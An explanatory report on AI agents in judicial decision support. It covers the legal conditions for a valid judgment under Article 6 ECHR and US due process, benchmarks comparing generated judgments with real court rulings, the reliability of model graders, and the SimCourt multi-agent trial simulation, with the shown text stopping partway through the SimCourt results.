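# AI agents in judicial decision support: procedural fairness and the reliability of generated judgments

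## What a valid judgment requires and where AI agents come in

A judgment is a court's written decision in a case. It sets out the court's findings of fact, its legal reasons and an order, such as one requiring a party to pay the other money. Judges in several countries now use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise case papers and draft parts of their rulings, and some have issued rulings with errors that a model introduced. Researchers have also built systems in which several AI programs simulate a whole trial from the case papers, and one program takes the role of judge and writes the judgment.

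Most of the legal conditions for a valid judgment concern who decided the case and what happened beforehand, and only a few concern the text. An AI agent can therefore produce a document that looks like a judgment without settling whether it could bind anyone.

### From an unpaid invoice to an enforceable order

In a small, invented case, a printer delivers menus to a restaurant and sends an invoice for €4,000. The owner refuses to pay because a quarter of the menus show the wrong prices, and the printer goes to court.

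European human rights law and US constitutional law both set requirements for how a court reaches a judgment. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) summarizes the case law on civil disputes. The Court's staff compile the guide, and it does not bind the judges. In the United States, the Constitution forbids government to take a person's property without due process of law. The core of due process in a civil case is notice of the claim and an opportunity to be heard. National codes of procedure add forms and deadlines that vary by country.

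The printer must first find a competent court, one with power over this kind of dispute and over this restaurant. "Tribunal" in Article 6 covers more than ordinary courts. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted the Court of Arbitration for Sport and a Greek committee for forestry disputes. But the body must be able to give a binding decision, so one that can only issue advisory opinions does not qualify, even if the authorities follow the great majority of them. It must also be able to examine every question of fact and law that matters to the dispute. In a 2020 case about the appointment of judges in Iceland, the Court added that a tribunal consists of judges selected on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. That requirement bears directly on whether a machine could be a tribunal, though it was not written with machines in mind.

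Next, the restaurant has to learn of the claim. Article 6 does not prescribe a form of service, but the European Court found a breach where one party never received the other's appeal and so could not respond. Under the American test, set in 1950, notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and let them object. Service can go wrong in ordinary invoice disputes. In *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2026, a bankrupt company had sued a customer over $50,000 in allegedly unpaid invoices and posted the court papers in a way that allegedly broke the rules on service by mail. The customer filed no answer, and in 2015 the bankruptcy court entered a default judgment, which is a judgment against a party that does not respond. In 2021 a marshal seized money from the customer's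 bank account.

Suppose the restaurant does receive the papers. It files a defence with photographs of the misprinted menus, and the printer replies that the owner approved the proofs. Each side may now see and comment on everything that anyone submits to influence the court's decision. This right to be heard extends to material that judges obtain for themselves. In *K.S. v. Finland* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach because judges had obtained documents containing reasoned opinions on the merits that the applicant had not seen. Whether such a document changed the result matters little, and saving time does not justify withholding it. Judges also may not surprise the parties with a new legal ground. In *Ben Amamou v. Italy* (2023), the European Court held the proceedings unfair because Italy's highest civil court had rejected a claim over traffic accident injuries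 on a criterion that neither the pleadings nor the lower courts had mentioned.

The right has limits. The European Court looks at the proceedings as a whole, and in a few unusual cases it has accepted non-disclosure because no comment could have altered the outcome. The parties are in principle entitled to an oral hearing at some level of court, but judges can decide purely legal or highly technical questions from written submissions alone. If the printer and the owner give conflicting accounts of a telephone call about the proofs, the case for hearing them in person is much stronger.

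The person who decides must be independent of the government and of both parties, and impartial between the parties. A body that lacks either quality is not a tribunal for the purposes of Article 6. The European Court applies part of this requirement to experts, because their opinions influence outcomes. In *Test-Achats v. Belgium* (2022) it found a breach where an expert appointed by the court chaired a university institute that had entered a partnership with one of the parties, even though the other party had been free to criticise the expert's report.

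The judge then has to make findings of fact about how many menus were wrong and who approved what. The Convention has no rules of evidence, and the European Court will not question a national court's findings unless they are arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable. But it requires the national court to properly examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence. A finding that the owner approved the proofs needs some support in what the parties submitted.

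A valid judgment must also give reasons, and the case law on this is fairly precise. The European Court of Human Rights does not expect a detailed answer to every argument, but a submission that would decide the case needs a specific and express reply. The misprints are such a submission, since they could reduce the bill by €1,000. A judgment that ordered full payment and only remarked that the defence was unconvincing would probably fall short. The reasons must also be good enough for the losing party to use any right of appeal. A higher court may adopt a lower court's reasons, provided that the higher court itself addressed the essential issues. In *Hansen v. Norway* (2014), an appeal court had turned an appeal away by repeating the procedural code's wording that the appeal clearly would not succeed, and the European Court found this inadequate. A court must therefore give reasons in the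 text and actually consider the points in it, but a reader can directly check only that the text contains reasons.

Finally, the judge makes an order, say for €3,000, and the printer can enforce it. The European Court treats prompt implementation of a final judgment as part of the right to a court. Article 6 does not oblige states to create courts of appeal, but where they exist, the same guarantees apply. An appeal court with full power over facts and law can often correct what went wrong in the lower court. Small formal defects do not always amount to a violation. When a court in Montenegro issued a decision without a signature and stamp and promptly corrected the omission, the European Court found no violation.

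### Valid, correct and well written

A judgment is legally valid if it meets the law's conditions for binding the parties. People often confuse validity with whether the judgment is correct or well written.

The US Supreme Court distinguished a judgment's validity from its correctness in *United Student Aid Funds, Inc. v. Espinosa* (2010). Francisco Espinosa filed a bankruptcy plan to repay the principal on his student loans but not the interest. The law allowed this only if the court first found that repayment would cause "undue hardship", but the bankruptcy court approved the plan without that finding. The creditor received notice of the plan but neither objected nor appealed. Years later, it asked the courts to declare the order void. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the order was a legal error but still bound the creditor. A federal judgment is void only in rare cases, where the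 court made a certain type of jurisdictional error or where a party was denied notice or the opportunity to be heard, in violation of due process.

If the judge in the invoice claim overlooks the misprints and awards €4,000, the judgment is wrong but probably valid, and the restaurant must appeal within the time limit. If the restaurant never learned of the claim, even a judgment for the correct sum can be challenged as invalid.

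Breaches differ in their effect, though. In American federal courts, a procedural fault outside those narrow categories gives the loser a ground of appeal, which lapses if unused. The European Court can rule that a state has violated the Convention, but it does not annul national judgments. Even a void judgment can stand in practice. In the dispute over the $50,000 of invoices, the customer argued that no time limit could apply to a challenge because a void judgment is a legal nullity. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a party must challenge an allegedly void judgment within a reasonable time. It left open whether the faulty service had made this one void. The customer did not contend that it had met the time limit, so the judgment stayed in force. A defective machine-written judgment may likewise become as binding as a sound one if nobody notices the defect in time.

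Good writing is not evidence that a judgment is valid or correct. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) tells judges in England and Wales that one sign of AI-produced court papers is text that seems persuasive and well written but on closer inspection contains obvious errors of substance. Automated text could contradict a ruling well before language models existed. In the Espinosa case, the bankruptcy court's one-page discharge order from 1997 contained a paragraph that exempted student loans from the discharge, the opposite of what the court had approved. The appeal judges suspected that the court had generated the order automatically, and the bankruptcy court later struck out the paragraph as a clerical mistake.

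Researchers usually test a generated judgment by comparing it with the reference judgment, the real court's decision in the same case, or by asking lawyers to grade it. The comparison measures agreement with one court, which is a reasonable though imperfect stand-in for correctness, and the grades mostly measure quality. Neither test can establish validity, because a valid judgment requires notice, a hearing and a competent judge, and a generated text has none of these unless a court supplies them.

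### Language models and agents

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. A public chatbot therefore answers with the most likely combination of words, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary points out to judges that this is not necessarily the most accurate answer. Sometimes the answer contains a hallucination, which is content that the model invents and presents as real, such as a case that does not exist. The English guidance also uses the word for misstatements of law and factual errors. The narrower sense is more practical because invented sources and misread ones need different checks. A clerk can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether the judgment misreads it.

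Retrieval is the usual remedy for invented sources. Before the model writes, a search program looks up statutes and past cases and adds them to the model's input. The model can then work from real texts, but it can still misread them, and the search can return a repealed statute.

An agent is a language model that has a role, a memory and tools, and acts over many steps. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move to agents to three weaknesses of a language model used alone: it hallucinates, it loses track of long, multi-stage procedures, and its knowledge of the law stops at the end of its training. Retrieval and other tools address hallucination and outdated knowledge. Agents handle long procedures by planning, which breaks a task into smaller ones, and by using a memory of notes and earlier results, which the program feeds back to the model when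 needed. Many systems add reflection, in which the model checks its own draft for contradictions and gaps in the evidence, or have several agents check one another.

In the invoice claim, an agent might start by listing the points in dispute. It would then search for the rule on defective goods, read the emails about the proofs, note in its memory that the owner approved version two, calculate the interest with a calculator and write a draft. Finally, it would compare the draft with the file. A plain model with the same papers would produce the judgment in one pass. The agent's steps leave a record that a judge can inspect, but an early mistake can affect all the steps that follow. If the printer used version three, the note about version two will cause errors in every later step, and a final check against the same notes will not reveal them.

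### Six steps from clerical help to deciding alone

In *JudgeGPT*, a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) sort judicial AI by whether it is used for core judicial functions, court management or dealings with the public. The article *AI Jurisprudence* instead classifies it by six levels of automation. The level of automation is more informative for questions of validity, because the legal conditions apply to the decision and the level shows how much of that decision the machine makes.

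| Step | The machine's part in the invoice claim | The judge's part |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Transcribes the hearing, sorts the papers | Everything that bears on the outcome |
| Research and summary | Finds the rule on defective goods, condenses the emails | Reads the papers, finds the facts, decides |
| Drafting reasons | Writes up a ruling the judge has already made | Decides first, then checks the draft |
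| Proposing the outcome | Recommends €3,000, with reasons | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Running the hearing | Questions the parties, rules on their requests | Supervises, or only signs |
| Deciding alone | Issues the order | None, unless a party appeals |

Clerical help is the least contentious. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists emails, memoranda and the transcription of meetings among the suitable uses. Some of this help also goes to the parties. In a speech, Lord Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recalled an earlier proposal for an online court whose automated triage would help people without lawyers put a simple claim into a form that the court and the opponent could understand. A program that helps the printer phrase the claim also slightly shapes what the restaurant has to answer.

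The same English guidance is more cautious about research and summary. It accepts summaries if the judge checks them, and advises against using AI to find law that the judge cannot verify independently. It also describes the legal analysis of public chatbots as unconvincing, but that assessment dates from October 2025 and newer models have probably made it outdated. Chinese courts have a national system that finds and analyses similar cases. Research and summary also include work on the facts, which can come close to deciding the case. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that a South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile car payments. In a debt claim, such a reconciliation settles how much the debtor still owes, which is a finding of fact and often the only one in dispute.

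Automated drafting is appealing because writing judgments can be repetitive. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a Brazilian federal judge, describe how judges collect the relevant data and then write almost identical judgments again and again. Brazilian courts are building their own generative systems for core judicial work, and some Chinese software drafts judgments. This step differs from the next in whether the judge has decided before the draft arrives. If the draft comes first and already contains an outcome, the judge is reviewing a proposal, whatever the court calls the tool.

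Predictive systems, which base recommendations on patterns in past cases, existed before language models. They include the risk assessment tools that caused concern in American courts. Newer research systems use agents. In one that Liu and colleagues describe, several agents in judicial roles reason about a case separately and then discuss it until they agree. Another adds a reliability check to keep a debate among agents stable. Both systems predict judgments, which is a different task from giving them. A prediction can be accurate even if it relies on patterns that no judge could cite as a reason.

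The law also limits how far a judge may rely on a proposal. In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights applied the principle that a court must not abandon any element of its judicial function. France's highest administrative court had treated a minister's opinion on a treaty as settling the point. A judge who routinely signed whatever a model recommended would be open to a similar objection, because even a genuine signature would leave open whether the judge had decided anything.

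At the fifth step, AI agents conduct the procedure themselves. So far this has happened mainly in simulated trials, where several agents act out a hearing based on the case file. One of them, the judge agent, plays the judge and writes the judgment. SimCourt follows the procedure of Chinese criminal courts, AgentCourt sets lawyer agents against each other, and a related system simulates the five stages of a civil mediation. No one can lose money or liberty in these simulations, and no live witness gives testimony that differs from the file.

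AI agents that decide cases alone are mostly still proposals for minor disputes. Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, reports that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge in London, saw "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making and gave traffic and parking disputes as examples. Private arbitration has moved a little further. *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview, discusses an AI Arbitrator for disputes that can be settled on written documents alone, which had one case on its docket at the time. Some Chinese localities offer what Ferrari and colleagues call "robojudges", though the term does not specify how much a human judge still checks. The senior judges of England and Wales have ruled out AI deciding alone in their own courts. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*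 of October 2026, AI is to support judicial decision-making and not replace it.

Article 6 does not clearly rule out automated first decisions. If a tribunal must consist of judges selected for competence and integrity, a program on its own is not one. But the European Court of Human Rights allows bodies that fall short of Article 6 to decide first, as long as a court with full jurisdiction and the usual guarantees can review the decision afterwards. It developed that rule largely for administrative authorities and professional disciplinary boards. A government could argue that the rule also covers an automated first decision on a parking fine, if the driver can get a complete rehearing before a judge. It is unclear whether the Court would agree, and much would depend on how many drivers could realistically use that right.

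The middle of the scale has the most evidence. Comparisons with real judgments test drafting and the choice of outcome. Experiments that compare models with human judges mainly test the choice of outcome, as do studies that change an irrelevant detail of the case. Trials with working judges cover research, summary and drafting, and surveys of judges and the record of faulty rulings mostly concern the same three tasks. There is little evidence on running a hearing beyond simulated trials. The material on deciding alone is largely legal argument, along with whatever one is willing to infer from experiments in which models chose outcomes that bound nobody.

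## Generated judgments compared with real ones

To compare a generated judgment with the reference judgment, researchers usually remove the court's reasons and order from the published text and give the rest to a model, which writes the missing parts. In the invoice claim, the model would read the court's findings about the misprints and the proofs, then explain how much the restaurant owes.

This test is easy to repeat for thousands of cases, but it leaves out much of a judge's work. The findings of fact come from a court that had already heard both sides and probably knew how it would decide when it wrote them. A model that starts from those findings doesn't have to choose between conflicting accounts of what happened.

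### Reasoning in American opinions

In *COURTREASONER*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write the reasoning section of a US court opinion. They chose 50 opinions, mainly from appeal courts, and turned the opening of one part of each court's analysis into a legal question. The model received this question with the background and facts, and had to argue for an assigned side and cite earlier cases. Because the side was assigned, the test measures how well a model justifies a result, not whether it would have reached the right one.

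All five systems could search for sources. Three were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4o Deep Research and o3 with web search, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. The fourth was an open-source research agent. The researchers built the fifth, a retrieval system that searched 6.7 million American cases and passed the ten best matches to o3. Because the original opinions are online, an agent could find one and copy it, so the researchers banned citations of the original case. In many runs they also deleted the fact that had mattered most to the court, so that the model needed a different argument for the same side. In other runs the model had to argue for the side that had lost.

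American lawyers and paralegals assessed 292 outputs. For each cited case, they checked whether it was relevant, whether the model had identified the conditions for applying its rule, and whether the argument showed that the facts met those conditions. In the invoice claim, a model might cite a precedent under which a buyer who approves a sample cannot later complain about visible defects. It would have to identify that the rule applies only if the delivered menus matched the sample, and show that they did. Each output received a score from 0 to 4 for citations, conditions and arguments.

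More than 60% of the outputs from leading models contained at least one invalid argument, and more than 53% contained at least one irrelevant citation. With all the facts available, GPT-4o Deep Research averaged 3.33 for citations, 2.96 for conditions and 3.08 for arguments. A 3 for citations means that about half of the cited cases were only remotely relevant. Only 38% of its outputs earned a 4 for citations, and 21% earned a 4 for arguments.

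Deleting the most important fact lowered GPT-4o's averages to 3.00, 2.65 and 2.65. Gemini wrote the longest texts, about 5,000 words on average, but scored only 2.07, 2.30 and 2.17 under the same condition. GPT-4o did worst when it argued for the losing side, with 2.42, 2.17 and 2.25. Han and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to reason from the other side, but the losing side may simply have had weaker arguments. The sample may also be smaller than the 50 outputs the paper lists, because the published percentages for this condition all correspond to twelfths, which suggests that only about a dozen were scored.

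The lawyers also described the faults in their own words, and GPT-4o sorted the comments into types. Factual errors and quotations without a source were the most common, at 24% each, followed by circular reasoning at 20%. In one case, o3 discussed whether an agreed judgment was enforceable, although the law did not allow an appeal against it. A court that followed this draft would have ruled on a question outside its power, a more serious error than choosing a bad precedent. Invented cases have already appeared in issued rulings, but there is no separate figure for them here, so the 53% is not a hallucination rate.

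OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in this experiment, so its error rates no longer describe the best systems. A court should not use those rates as evidence for or against a current product.

### Whole judgments

Much of the research on complete judgments uses Chinese cases. China has a national online database of judgments, and their standard structure lets a program separate the facts from the reasons and the order.

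Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JuDGE*, assembled 2,505 criminal judgments and set aside 501 of them for testing. The model reads the court's description of the facts, about 650 Chinese characters on average, and writes the full judgment. A program then extracts the charges, the cited articles of law, the prison term and the fine. It scores a prison term or fine with this formula:

score = 1 − |model's figure − court's figure| ÷ the larger of the two

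If the court imposed 12 months and the model generated a sentence of 18, the score is 1 − 6/18, or 0.67. A generated sentence of 8 months would also score 0.67, although the first error lengthens the defendant's sentence and the second shortens it.

For charges and cited articles, the program calculates precision (the share of the model's charges and citations that match the court's) and recall (the share of the court's charges and citations that the model found). It combines them into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model loses points both for leaving out an article the court cited and for adding one it didn't.

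One of the best systems was a small Qwen model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on the remaining judgments and supported with retrieval. It scored 0.96 for charges, 0.77 for cited articles, 0.68 for prison terms and 0.55 for fines. The same model without the extra training and retrieval scored 0.92, 0.62, 0.67 and 0.51. Training and retrieval together improved the citations considerably but barely improved the sentences. Retrieval also added errors, because it supplied ten articles per case, while the courts cited about four, and the models used some of the irrelevant ones.

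*CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides each of 500 cases into four writing tasks: the defence, the findings of fact, the legal reasoning and the order. Each task starts from the real documents, so a mistake in one task cannot affect the next. This design shows which tasks are hard for a model, but not how an agent's early mistakes carry into later tasks in practice.

The fact-finding task is closer to a judge's work than the other benchmarks. The model receives the claim, the defence and about eight pieces of evidence, and must establish what happened. But published judgments often list the evidence without its contents, so legal experts wrote the contents to fit the court's findings. They added evidence where the findings did not follow from the existing evidence, and excluded anything uncertain or possibly forged. Because the resulting file always supports the court's version of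 events, the task tests whether a model can assemble consistent evidence but hardly tests how it would treat a lying witness.

GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average for findings of fact, 4.75. A larger Qwen model led the other three tasks, with 4.97 for the defence, 6.19 for the reasoning and 4.46 for the order. Three legal experts also marked 600 texts from three of the models, with averages from 4.16 to 6.02. Judging by the grading instructions, the real document would probably earn about 8, so the gap to a real judgment is smaller than the 10-point scale implies. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

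*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,462 civil, criminal and administrative judgments. Administrative cases are disputes with public authorities. The models received the court's findings of fact and wrote the reasons and the order. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average for each type of case, with the following scores out of 1.

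| What the score compares | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed issues | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Legal reasons | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Cited articles | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Charges | 0.97 | – | – |
| Main punishment, such as a prison term | 0.79 | – | – |
| Whether the claims succeed | – | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Fines or sums to pay | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

GPT-5.4 was better at identifying what the parties disagreed about than at finding the court's legal basis or the right sum. It scored 0.64, 0.47 and 0.52 on cited articles. Some of this gap probably reflects Chinese citation habits. LegalOne, a specialized legal model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 0.72 on cited articles in criminal cases, well ahead of GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 did better overall in civil and administrative cases.

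The prison-term score of 0.79 is higher than the 0.68 from 2025, but the two benchmarks contain different cases, so the difference is only a rough sign of progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than those in the table. But the scores may be inflated, because the judgments are public and Hu and colleagues cannot rule out that models saw some of them in training.

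The Brazilian benchmark *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses examination questions with official marking schemes instead of real judgments. Its 74 questions come from eight recent examinations for aspiring judges, and 16 of them require a full civil or criminal judgment. Gemini 3 Pro again did best, scoring 6.97 out of 10 among 23 models. Averaged over all the models, civil judgments scored lowest, at 3.89, compared with 4.39 for criminal judgments and 4.68 for legal analysis questions. Civil cases were also harder than criminal ones in the Chinese tests, perhaps because the claims and remedies vary more.

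### How a defective judgment can score well

Suppose the real court ordered the restaurant to pay the printer €3,000 in a 1,000-word judgment. A model reproduces the judgment word for word but adds a 60-word paragraph awarding the printer another €300 for damage to its reputation. The printer never asked for this, and in many countries a civil court may not award a party more than it claimed. The extra award also breaches the restaurant's right to be heard, because the restaurant never had a chance to answer it.

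ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between, and compares its length with that of the texts. The defective judgment would score about 0.97 out of 1. Related measures such as BERTScore also account for paraphrases, but one extra paragraph would hardly change their scores either.

Overlap scores can even reward copying. In *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote appeal judgments from the first court's judgment and any new facts. A stripped-down version of the system repeated passages of the first judgment and scored 0.331 on ROUGE-L, an overlap measure, while the full system scored 0.272. Yet the full system was better at predicting whether the appeal court would overturn the judgment, and a language model used as a grader also rated its texts higher.

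**Matching of cited articles and outcomes.** If the model based the extra €300 on an article that the court had already cited, the citation score would be 1. The formula for sums would give 1 − 300/3,300, or 0.91. Both judgments grant the claim in part, so the defective one would get full credit for the outcome. Matching helps catch a wrong charge or a missing payment, which word overlap often misses. But it does not show whether the model applied an article correctly, and it penalizes a sound judgment that relies on a different, equally suitable provision.

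**Expert marks.** A lawyer with the printer's claim at hand would probably notice that it does not mention reputation, but much depends on what the lawyer is asked to mark. The scoring scheme of Han and colleagues covers citations, conditions and arguments, and a well-argued paragraph on reputation could earn full marks on all three. Their annotators did catch the agreed judgment that was not open to appeal, so experts can find such defects without a specific question. But expert marking is slow and expensive. Their study took about 300 hours, at $40 to $50 an hour or more. Experts also disagree. In the study by Li and colleagues, agreement between the three experts, corrected for chance, was between 0.43 and 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

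A model grader that sees the reference judgment would probably detect the additional award, but it might count it as a minor difference or even as thoroughness. For the order, Li and colleagues instruct the grader to check that the result fits the facts and the law and that the cited provisions are correct, but not that the order stays within the claim. In that task, the model that writes the order does not receive the claim.

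### How far model graders can be trusted

Model graders make large tests affordable, and most of the newer benchmarks use them in some form. The evidence on their reliability is mixed.

Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.75 between GPT-4o's scores and those of the experts, compared with 0.375 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore. A value of 1 would mean that a metric put the texts in the same order as the experts did. But ranking the three models by their published average scores in each task, then averaging the correlations over the four tasks, gives exactly 0.75. The figure therefore seems to show how well GPT-4o ranks three models, not how reliably it grades an individual judgment, which is what matters to a court checking a draft.

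Agreement among graders is not enough to show that their scores are reliable. The four graders that Pires and colleagues used ranked the 23 models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. When GPT-5.2 answered with access to the official marking schemes, the graders gave its answers an average of 9.96 out of 10. This shows that they give high scores to answers that contain what the schemes list. They could still share a weakness, such as a preference for long or formal texts, and the researchers have not yet had people check the scores.

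Model graders have been stricter than human graders in some studies and more lenient in others. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test with short questions about statutes, a model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It rejected an answer that the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in 0.9%. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded longer answers that models had written for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave them higher marks than the official committee did and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee identified.

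A grader may also be less reliable on machine-written texts. *BenGER* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with human reviewers on solutions to German legal problems. Their average scores were almost identical, but GPT-5.4-mini passed a formal test for replacing a reviewer only on solutions written by people, and failed it on those written by models. The study had too few reviewers to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to validate a grader on student essays and then use it on generated judgments.

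Consistency is another problem. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), a test covering only 30 documents from the European Court of Human Rights, model graders often disagreed with one another about the same document, while the human expert's assessments were stable. The graders that Han and colleagues tried also performed inconsistently. Claude 3.7's scores for arguments had a 0.81 correlation with the lawyers' scores when GPT-4o argued for the losing side, but zero correlation when GPT-4o argued for the winning side with all the facts.

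Hu and colleagues reduce these problems by narrowing the grader's task. The grader extracts items such as charges and sums, or labels whether two points match, and a fixed formula calculates the score. Extraction was correct in 99.4% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.89 for administrative orders and 0.70 for legal reasons. This is a clear improvement over asking for an overall grade, but the method finds only the kinds of errors its designers anticipated. The €300 for reputation, for example, would appear as a small discrepancy in the total.

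### When the real court is a poor yardstick

Even a perfect grader would be comparing the generated judgment with a real one that may be wrong. According to the official statistics that Yang and colleagues cite, Chinese appeal courts overturned or changed 10% to 11% of the judgments they reviewed between 2021 and 2023, more than 637,000 cases. This rate does not directly measure how often courts err, because losing parties do not appeal at random, and because Chinese appeal courts can consider new evidence, so some of the overturned or changed judgments were reasonable when issued. But any large collection of first-instance judgments will contain some that were wrong, and a model that reproduced them all, mistakes included, would get a perfect score.

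Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can recognize a judgment that an appeal court would overturn. They used 1,000 appeals, half of them successful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right in 66.5% of cases. A sequence of four Qwen agents, which identified the issues, looked up the law, predicted the result and wrote the judgment, was right in 67.2%, compared with 61.4% for the same Qwen model alone. These models, too, are no longer the strongest. The balanced sample matters because appeal courts upheld 89% of the judgments in the full collection. A model that always agreed with the first court would be right 89% of the time on that collection but would miss every judgment that was overturned.

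Researchers can try to remove bad judgments beforehand. Su and colleagues had two law students check each judgment for faults in the reasoning, the cited law and the sentence, and kept only the judgments both students approved. This probably removed some errors, but it also removed judgments on which the students disagreed, which may be the cases where a court most needs to know how a model behaves.

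Some cases have more than one defensible outcome. In the invoice claim, one judge might deduct the full €1,000 for the misprinted menus, while another might deduct only €500 because the owner had approved the proofs and shared the blame. If the reference judgment orders €3,000, a model that orders €3,500 for good reasons scores 0.86 for the sum, while one that orders €3,000 for no good reason scores 1. Human assessments of legal work also vary widely. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average, a spread comparable to several grades in German legal examinations.

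The official marking schemes in the Brazilian benchmark do not depend on a single court, and they can credit each necessary step of the reasoning. But they record what an examination board expected, which Pires and colleagues acknowledge may differ from good practice in court. For the invoice claim, a better marking scheme would accept either deduction if the reasons supported it and reject any award that the printer had not claimed.

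## Simulated trials run by several agents

In a simulated trial, agents act out the hearing before the judge agent writes its decision. Simulated trials therefore cover an earlier stage of a case than the comparisons with real judgments, and are the closest thing to evidence on whether agents could conduct court procedure.

Simulating the hearing seems to improve the judgment somewhat, though other features of these systems may account for part of the gain. The evidence on whether agents follow procedure is less favourable, and it depends heavily on whether researchers count completed steps or ask readers for their impression.

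### How SimCourt conducts a criminal trial

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, describe SimCourt, a system built mainly at Tsinghua University. It takes in the defendant's details, the indictment and the evidence, and returns a transcript of the whole hearing with a judgment at the end. The hearing has five stages and five agents: a judge, a prosecutor, a defence attorney, a defendant and a stenographer.

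1. **Preparation.** The stenographer reads out the rules of the court. The judge agent checks identities, explains the defendant's rights and asks whether anyone objects to the judge.
2. **Investigation.** The prosecutor and the attorney question the defendant about what happened. The judge agent may add questions.
3. **Evidence.** Each side presents its evidence, and the other side examines it.
4. **Debate.** The two sides argue about the offence, the law and the sentence.
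5. **Final statement.** The defendant has the last word, and the judge agent issues the judgment.

Each agent combines a language model, DeepSeek-V3 in the main experiment, with three modules that add text to the model's input. The profile module describes the agent's role and its tasks at each stage. The memory module keeps everything said in the current stage as short-term memory and a summary of earlier stages as long-term memory. The strategy module contains a plan for the case. The prosecutor and the attorney each have one plan for attacking the other side's position and another for defending their own, the defendant has a plan for defence, and the judge has a list of points to clarify before it can decide on guilt and sentence.

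Each agent writes its plan before the hearing opens. It drafts search queries and sends them to a commercial service that finds and summarizes similar cases. It then lists the articles of law that look relevant and fetches their wording from a collection of 55,347 provisions. The tool looks up articles by name and number, so the agent gets the real text, but only of the articles it listed.

Between stages, every agent goes through a step that Zhang and colleagues call reflection, in which it revises its plan based on what the other agents said and on new lookups. It then combines the old summary and the latest stage into a new summary, and the program clears the short-term memory. This keeps the input short, but later stages have no access to remarks that the summary omits. If a defendant mentions during the investigation that he returned the stolen phone, and the summary leaves this out,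 the judge agent may sentence him without taking it into account.

### What the hearing adds to the sentence

Zhang and colleagues ran SimCourt on 200 real cases, five for each of 40 common charges, and compared the sentences with those of the real courts. All were first-instance cases with a single defendant. For prison terms they used two measures:

hit rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[Lᵢ ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Uᵢ]

relative error = (1/N) × Σ |Pᵢ − Tᵢ| ÷ Tᵢ

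N is the number of cases, Pᵢ is the term the judge agent imposed in case i, and Tᵢ is the real term. Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the limits of the statutory range that contains the real term. The expression in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so the hit rate is the share of cases in which the simulated sentence falls in the same statutory range as the real one.

Suppose the law allows up to three years for a minor theft, the court imposed 10 months and the judge agent imposes 30. This counts as a hit, although the agent's sentence is three times as long as the court's. The relative error of 2 reflects the difference much better. But relative error is also biased, because it can never exceed 1 when the agent's sentence is too short and has no upper limit when it is too long. Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out cases without a numerical prison term, such as death sentences.

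| System | Hit rate, prison term | Relative error, prison term | Right on probation | Right on whether to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.850 | 0.445 | 0.470 | 0.660 |
| AgentCourt | 0.865 | 0.464 | 0.500 | 0.670 |
| AgentsCourt | 0.875 | 0.602 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| SimCourt | 0.880 | 0.350 | 0.730 | 0.835 |
| SimCourt without the hearing | 0.870 | 0.413 | 0.505 | 0.680 |
| SimCourt without memory | 0.850 | 0.370 | 0.695 | 0.830 |
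| SimCourt without strategy | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.660 | 0.675 |

SimCourt's hit rate is higher than the plain model's by six cases out of 200. Its reduction in relative error is more convincing and is statistically significant. The largest differences are in probation and fines. The plain model was right about probation slightly less than half the time, while SimCourt was right in 146 cases.

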